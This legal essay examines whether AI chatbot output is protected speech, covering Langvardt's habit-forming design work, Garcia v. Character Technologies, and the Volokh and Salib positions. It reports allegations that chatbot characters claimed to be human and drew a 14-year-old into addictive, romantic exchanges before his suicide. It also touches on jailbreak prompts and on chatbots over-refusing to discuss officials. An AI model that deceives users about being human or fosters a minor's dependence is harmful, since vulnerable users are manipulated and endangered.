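Many of the laws that now worry technology companies target features that keep people using a product, and do not mention viewpoints. In *Regulating Habit-Forming Technology*, Langvardt (2019) compares app developers to slot machine designers, who try to maximize "time on device". He writes that most users spend about five hours a day on their phones, which is more than they would like, and that a substantial minority develop problems similar to compulsive gambling.

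The Regulatory Review's *Put the Phone Down* (2019) lists a range of remedies that Langvardt proposes. The mildest are warnings and reports of how long someone has been using an app. Stronger rules would require apps to set time limits by default, require breaks after long sessions, or ban features such as bright red notification badges. Legislators could also cap what a user may spend, perhaps at $100 a month, to make addictive design less profitable.

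Langvardt expected First Amendment challenges to much of this, because courts treat software, games and social media as expression, and he was not sure how much would survive. He argued that such rules restrict very little of companies' expression and may improve users' speech by giving them time to think. A year later, he named this the user-centered approach.

A 2025 post on The Volokh Conspiracy takes the opposite view. It argues that the First Amendment protects features that some people find hard to give up but others, probably most, enjoy, so general claims about dopamine should not be enough to restrict them. This objection is strong against a ban on endless scrolling for adults, but much weaker against a timer that users can switch off.

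Courts have so far given Langvardt's side some support. The Ninth Circuit left in place most of a California law on addictive social media feeds for minors but ruled against its restriction on showing like counts, according to *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*. Illinois survived TikTok's motion to dismiss after arguing that a recommendation system built only to maximize engagement expresses nothing, as JOLT Digest reports. The Sling's *The First Amendment Does Not Grant Carte Blanche to Social Media* describes two recent trial-court losses for Meta, one of them before a California jury. Trial verdicts and early rulings do not settle the constitutional question, but judges are evidently willing to treat a feature separately from the speech it delivers.

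A chatbot makes that separation harder. A law can regulate a red notification badge without restricting any post, but in a chatbot the words themselves may keep the user there.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character Technologies ran an app on which users talked to chatbots playing fictional people, celebrities and other roles. The app was rated for ages twelve and up until August 2024. The order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) recounts the complaint's allegations, which Judge Conway had to accept as true at that stage.

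Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He quit his basketball team, and a therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged messages with a character who asked him to come home to her, and died by suicide.

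His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google for product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, among other claims. Her design claims were about how human the characters seemed. The characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm", an ellipsis showed them "typing", and many insisted that they were real people. Garcia (2025) later told a Senate committee about a memory feature that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

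The defendants answered that the First Amendment barred every claim because users had a right to receive the characters' speech. Conway first held that the company could raise its users' rights. A party normally cannot invoke someone else's rights in court, but courts make exceptions for sellers. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. She added in a footnote that the chatbot is not a person and has no rights.

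The company still had to show that there was speech for users to receive, and it failed to do so. Its lawyers compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media. Conway replied that *how* the chatbot resembled those things was what mattered, and that the lawyers had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Her refusal to treat the output as speech applied only "at this stage".

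Conway's refusal was narrower than Garcia's lawyers took it to be. The Tech Justice Law Project announced that the output is not protected speech because it lacks human intention, but the ruling left the company free to make a better argument later, as its spokesperson told Courthouse News it would. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* points to the same qualifier, "at this stage", and calls it odd that the company relied on listeners' rights without clearly claiming to be a publisher. Conway let most of the claims go forward but dismissed the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

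The company requested permission for an immediate appeal, and FIRE, a free speech group, filed a brief in support, which it describes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case then settled, and as of December 2026 no other chatbot case appears to have produced a definitive ruling.

Langvardt is not known to have written about *Garcia*. A court using his approach would look first at how a particular remedy would affect the app's users. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* notes that Garcia sought both damages and an order that would fundamentally change how the chatbots worked. The court could treat the parts of such an order differently. Users would lose almost nothing if the app removed the typing ellipsis or reminded them every hour that the character is a machine. The hourly reminder is close to what Langvardt recommended for apps in 2019. A rule that no character may ever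 claim to be human is more troublesome, because people use the app to make up stories, and a character who insists he is real is ordinary in fiction.

Damages are harder to assess because courts award them without specifying what the company must change. A company facing a large verdict might block every conversation that touched on suicide, including those of an adult writing a novel or a widow trying to understand her husband's death, which would repeat the Texas problem. A legislature could reduce this problem with a safe harbor, for instance by limiting liability for companies that verify ages and interrupt conversations when a minor seems to be in danger.

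A court would still have to answer the question Conway left open. On Facebook, users' speech is plainly at stake because users write the posts. Sewell wrote his own messages, but only a machine received them, and the lawsuit was about the replies. Unless users have a constitutional interest in receiving those replies, a court focused on users has much less to weigh.

The case also complicates the idea of siding with the user. In the platform disputes, users want to speak and a company restricts them, whereas Character Technologies gave Sewell what he kept coming back for. Langvardt argued in 2019 that regulating compulsive design increases users' freedom of choice. That argument is persuasive for a 14-year-old, but less so for an adult who says she values her companion chatbot and wants the state to leave it alone.

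## Comparison with Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, and with Salib

If people have a constitutional right to read what a chatbot writes, a court may not need to decide whose speech it is. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, rest their case for protecting AI output mainly on that right. In *AI outputs are not protected speech*, Peter Salib replies that the right exists but is much weaker than they suppose. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, reports that some scholars would protect AI output at least for the sake of its users, while others would not.

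### Developers, readers and writers

Volokh and colleagues start with the developer's First Amendment claim, arguing that an AI company tries to produce reliable answers much as a publisher sets up a newspaper to produce reliable reporting. They admit that this argument may protect too much, because companies do many things that affect what they publish, including firing people, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of them. Models also produce text that nobody at the company has seen or expected. The law professor Dan Burk compares such text to patterns in clouds, where people can find meaning that nobody put there. Volokh and colleagues think Burk goes too far, since developers build models to write things people will understand. But they leave the developer's claim open because they think users' rights may make it unnecessary to settle.

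Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's main argument rests on the interests of readers. If free speech exists so that citizens can govern themselves and look for the truth, it has to protect the people who weigh arguments as well as those who make them. Courts have protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the audience's sake. Courts sometimes say that the dead have no constitutional rights, yet living readers have a protected interest in reading Aristotle and Machiavelli.

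People also use chatbots to write. Several federal appeals courts have recognized a right to film police officers in public, because the footage helps people speak later. Volokh and colleagues would treat a chatbot like the camera. Volokh repeated the comparison at the Vanderbilt debate, where, as Lensing reports, he called AI output "a joint effort on your part and the AI company's part". This argument works well for a student's half-finished essay, but less well for a late-night conversation with a companion chatbot that the user never means to show anyone.

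AI companies could still be sued under protection on these terms. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, says that defamation law and other established exceptions still apply. In the podcast *AI And Free Speech*, Volokh and Bambauer discuss how these exceptions apply. If someone warned OpenAI that ChatGPT was repeating a particular libel and the company did nothing to block it, Volokh thinks a court could find a knowing or reckless falsehood by the company's employees.

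### Does a listener need a human speaker?

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office could deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to people who said they wanted it. The Court ruled that the law burdened the addressees' rights, and did not decide whether the senders, some of them foreign governments, had any rights. On the podcast, Volokh applies the case to AI, arguing that a ban on chatbots producing communist propaganda would interfere with the rights of Americans who want to read it.

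In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court reversed a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home and called the right to receive information and ideas "well established". But the Court relied heavily on the privacy of the home, so the case is weak support for a company that wants to distribute something to the public.

The listeners lost in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak at Stanford, and the government refused him a visa under a statute excluding advocates of world communism. The Court held that Mandel, as a foreigner abroad, had no First Amendment right to enter the country. It accepted that the academics had an interest in hearing him but held that the government needed only a legitimate and bona fide reason to keep him out.

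People wrote the propaganda, made the films and planned the lecture, so none of these cases decides whether a listener right can exist without a human speaker. Volokh and colleagues say it can, because the right depends on the value of the communication to the listener. Atkinson and colleagues answer that a city can remove a rock from a park without violating the rights of a visitor who finds it profound. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes the same point about a falling tree, whose crash does not become speech because someone hears it.

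These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a state that bans chatbot answers about abortion is trying to stop people from learning something, and a city that removes a rock usually isn't. Bambauer prefers to ask what the government is doing and why. If the harm it fears comes from people reading words and reacting to them, she would apply the First Amendment whoever or whatever produced the words.

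### Salib's premises

The argument of *AI outputs are not protected speech* has five premises:

1. Words are protected speech only if a speaker with constitutional rights is communicating something by them.
2. An AI model has no constitutional rights.
3. Developers do not communicate their own messages through what their models write.
4. Users do not either, unless they read the text and adopt it as their own.
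5. A company has no speech rights beyond those of the people who make it up.

Nobody with rights is therefore speaking when a chatbot answers a question, and the answer is not protected speech.

The claim that models lack rights is the easiest to defend. Most people have no First Amendment rights either, because they are foreigners living abroad, and courts have denied animals constitutional rights. In 1983, for example, a federal appeals court declined to hear a claim that a city had infringed the free speech of a talking cat named Blackie.

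The claim about developers is more contentious. Salib contrasts ChatGPT with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player works as a border agent in a totalitarian state. Its designer built the game to convey a message about such states, whereas OpenAI wanted a system that could write about anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably have no message. Salib compares tuning a model to raising a child to be kind, since a child who says that she loves Aunt Jennifer is not expressing her mother's feelings.

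This argument is persuasive for most output, but a lawsuit concerns particular output. A company can know nothing about rootworms and still decide exactly what its chatbot tells people about abortion. Salib replies that tuning a model may be expressive even if the model's answers are not the company's speech. That reply is hard to defend when employees wrote the position and the model merely rephrases it.

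Salib's example for users is a haiku about fettuccine alfredo that he requested from GPT-4. The poem mentions cream, which is not in the traditional recipe, and he points out that the person who asked for the poem has not made that mistake herself. If she then recites it in the street, it becomes her speech. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) objects that denying protection would "excise human agency" from this new way of communicating. The objection has some force for someone who has revised a draft with a chatbot six times, because a law that blocks the seventh version interferes with her writing before she can adopt that version as her own.

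### What protection Salib leaves

Despite his title, Salib accepts that the First Amendment covers AI output indirectly, to protect people who listen to it or write with it, but at a lower level of scrutiny. When people use a chatbot as a source of ideas, he would apply the test from *Mandel*, which requires the government to have a legitimate and bona fide reason. When they use it as a tool for their own speech, he would apply intermediate scrutiny, as courts do to rules about loudspeakers and camping in parks.

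*Mandel* may not support such a general test. Sunstein thinks the decision depended on its immigration context. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court protected a foreign union organizer whom the government wanted to deport for his communist connections. He argues that both cases were about immigration, and that the organizer won because he lived in the United States and so had speech rights of his own. But deporting a resident also differs from refusing someone entry as a use of immigration power, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Salib's other case, *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), upheld limits on journalists' face-to-face interviews with prisoners, and courts defer to prison officials much as they defer to immigration officials.

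*Lamont* arose in neither setting, and the listeners won. Volokh and colleagues read the case better than Salib, who explains it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. Forced identification was certainly part of the problem, but it mattered because it deterred people from receiving mail they had a right to read.

Salib himself hesitates over bigoted output. A state may ban all threats by human speakers, but a ban on only racist threats would discriminate by viewpoint. *Mandel* suggests that the rule might be looser for AI, though he concedes that the case may be exceptional on this point. He thinks such a law has better prospects if courts treat AI as a tool, because the state could justify it by the concrete harm of discrimination at scale. In practice, he advises banning all threats, including racist ones.

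Other skeptics would still give output some protection. At the Vanderbilt debate, Alex Tsesis of Florida State University argued that legislatures should have meaningful latitude to require human oversight, because language models lack consciousness, intentionality and reasoning. Atkinson and colleagues also deny that output is speech, and they reject the argument from tools because a sculptor has no right to carve marble with a machine gun, however good the result. Their claim that generative AI cannot make significant innovations is out of date, but their legal argument rests on intention. They consider rational-basis scrutiny too weak, since restricting output can affect what people later say, so they propose a weak form of intermediate scrutiny. That standard is probably stricter than the test Salib takes from *Mandel*.

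Helen Norton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, takes a position between the two camps. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Norton on Nonhuman Speakers and the Constitution* (2026), she assumes that output counts as speech and has no identifiable human creator. Courts often require proof of a speaker's state of mind before allowing punishment, so that people will not be afraid to speak. Norton argues that these requirements should not apply to a machine, because it has no such fear. This weakens one of Salib's main reasons for avoiding full protection, which is that safety laws could not satisfy tests about intent. It also lets courts keep using the First Amendment to guard against what Norton calls "self-interested or clumsy regulation".

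### Three laws

Three hypothetical state laws show where these positions differ in practice. Langvardt has not discussed any such law for chatbots, so the results attributed to him here are inferences from his work on code and platforms.

Volokh and colleagues would strike down a ban on chatbots criticizing the governor, since their own example is a law restricting AI output that is critical of the government. Salib's approach would strike it down too, because a governor's wish to avoid criticism is not a bona fide reason for the ban, and intermediate scrutiny requires an aim unrelated to suppressing speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which makes much the same argument as Salib, says courts would be right to reject a ban on AI critiques of the government. Langvardt's approach would also condemn the ban, because it discriminates by viewpoint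 and would deprive voters of the criticism. The EFF's warning about such bans is therefore poor evidence for full protection, since weaker protection would also defeat them.

A subtler governor would fine companies for any false statement a chatbot makes about a public official, without having to prove fault. If the ordinary libel rules apply, as Volokh expects, the state must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. But Salib would probably uphold the law if the state enforced it evenhandedly, because he thinks the strict rules exist to avoid frightening speakers who have rights, and that a chatbot has none.

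But the company that trains a chatbot fears fines even though the chatbot doesn't, and readers lose something when the company becomes cautious. No developer can guarantee accuracy, so the cheapest way to comply would be to have the chatbot refuse to discuss officials at all. Langvardt and Rozenshtein made the same kind of prediction about Texas's platform law, and that prediction would count heavily against this law. Norton's proposal has a similar weakness if courts drop the fault requirement without replacing it.

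The law limiting engagement features for minors requires a break after an hour of conversation and forbids a chatbot to plead with a minor who is trying to leave. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reports that by October 2025 families had filed six lawsuits alleging, among other things, that companies designed chatbots to be addictive. Character.AI later went further than this law would and began removing open-ended chat for users under 18, according to University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*.

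Volokh and colleagues do not discuss such rules. The break rule would probably survive on their premises because it applies regardless of topic. The rule against pleading depends on content, so it would face strict scrutiny, and the state would need good evidence of harm. Salib's tests would probably allow both rules, since protecting children is a legitimate and substantial aim.

Langvardt proposed mandatory breaks for habit-forming apps in 2019, so the first rule is close to his recommendation. His reasoning also supports the second, because a teenager loses very little when a chatbot lets her leave. He might want an exception for a user who asks for a story in which a character begs someone to stay. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, supports protection for many outputs but says the key question is what a rule is meant to do and how enforcing it would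 affect speech. Langvardt asks nearly the same question, although Lyons starts from the opposite side.

A legislature might forbid companies to release a model that testers can induce to explain how to make chemical or biological weapons. Salib thinks that if output were fully protected, a law limited to the worst cases, such as instructions for making the nerve agent VX, might survive strict scrutiny, but he doubts that such a narrow law would work. Users regularly find prompts that get around a model's training, so he wants regulators to be able to act when a model explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, because it might also explain how to make something worse. Strict scrutiny would probably forbid that margin of safety.

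Courts might instead apply the rule from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets a state punish advocacy only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A court could not readily prove that a model intended anything, and testing before release is meant to catch the danger long before it is imminent. The two sides may disagree mainly about the tear gas, because Salib expects the law to survive under his own tests as long as regulators leave ordinary chemistry teaching alone. Lawfare adds that even if output were expressive, existing exceptions, such as the one for speech integral to crime, would almost certainly cover the worst instructions.

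Langvardt's reasoning would support the core of the ban, since few users have any legitimate need for a recipe for VX. He would probably ask how much useful chemistry the margin of safety keeps from users before accepting the rest of the ban.

### Where Langvardt would part from both

Langvardt agrees with Volokh and colleagues that what happens to users matters more than the company's claim to be an editor, and his remark that video games would deserve the same protection if they ran on magic fits their argument well. Like Salib, he is reluctant to let software companies escape regulation by pointing out that their products contain information. But his argument about dilution gives him reasons to worry about both positions. What follows is again inference.

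If courts protected all chatbot output as they protect books, they would soon face a restriction on weapons information that no judge wanted to strike down. Langvardt's account of the code cases suggests that courts would uphold it by weakening the First Amendment test. Norton's special rules for nonhuman speakers might reduce that danger, because a judge could apply them openly without changing the rules for people.

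Salib's approach carries a similar risk. To show that a safety law can refer to content and still get intermediate scrutiny, he relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), a zoning case about adult theaters. The Court decided it under the "secondary effects" doctrine, Langvardt's main example in 2016 of a weak test that spreads. The test Salib draws from *Mandel* could spread even further, because the case concerned a human being and nothing in the test is specific to machines. If a court adopted it outside immigration law, a later government could cite it to restrict Americans' access to foreign newspapers, and the dilution Langvardt fears would reach political speech.

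Langvardt's concern for users also differs from the right that Character Technologies asserted on its users' behalf in *Garcia*. On the company's argument, the users' interest always weighs against regulation, and the company describes that interest while profiting from their attention. Langvardt would have judges consider both what users lose from a rule and what they gain, including users like a teenager who wants to log off.

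A listener right does not have to shield the company from regulation. Volokh and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure rules may fit well with listeners' interests, and Norton points out that courts protect commercial speech when it serves those interests but not when it frustrates them. Still, a right protects the individual's own choice in a way that Langvardt's weighing does not. Suppose an adult asks a chatbot for the strongest case against a vaccine. Langvardt and Rozenshtein count freedom from disinformation among the public's interests, so a judge following them might conclude that she and everyone else would be better off if the chatbot refused. A listener right of the kind Volokh and colleagues defend would let her read the argument and make up her own mind.
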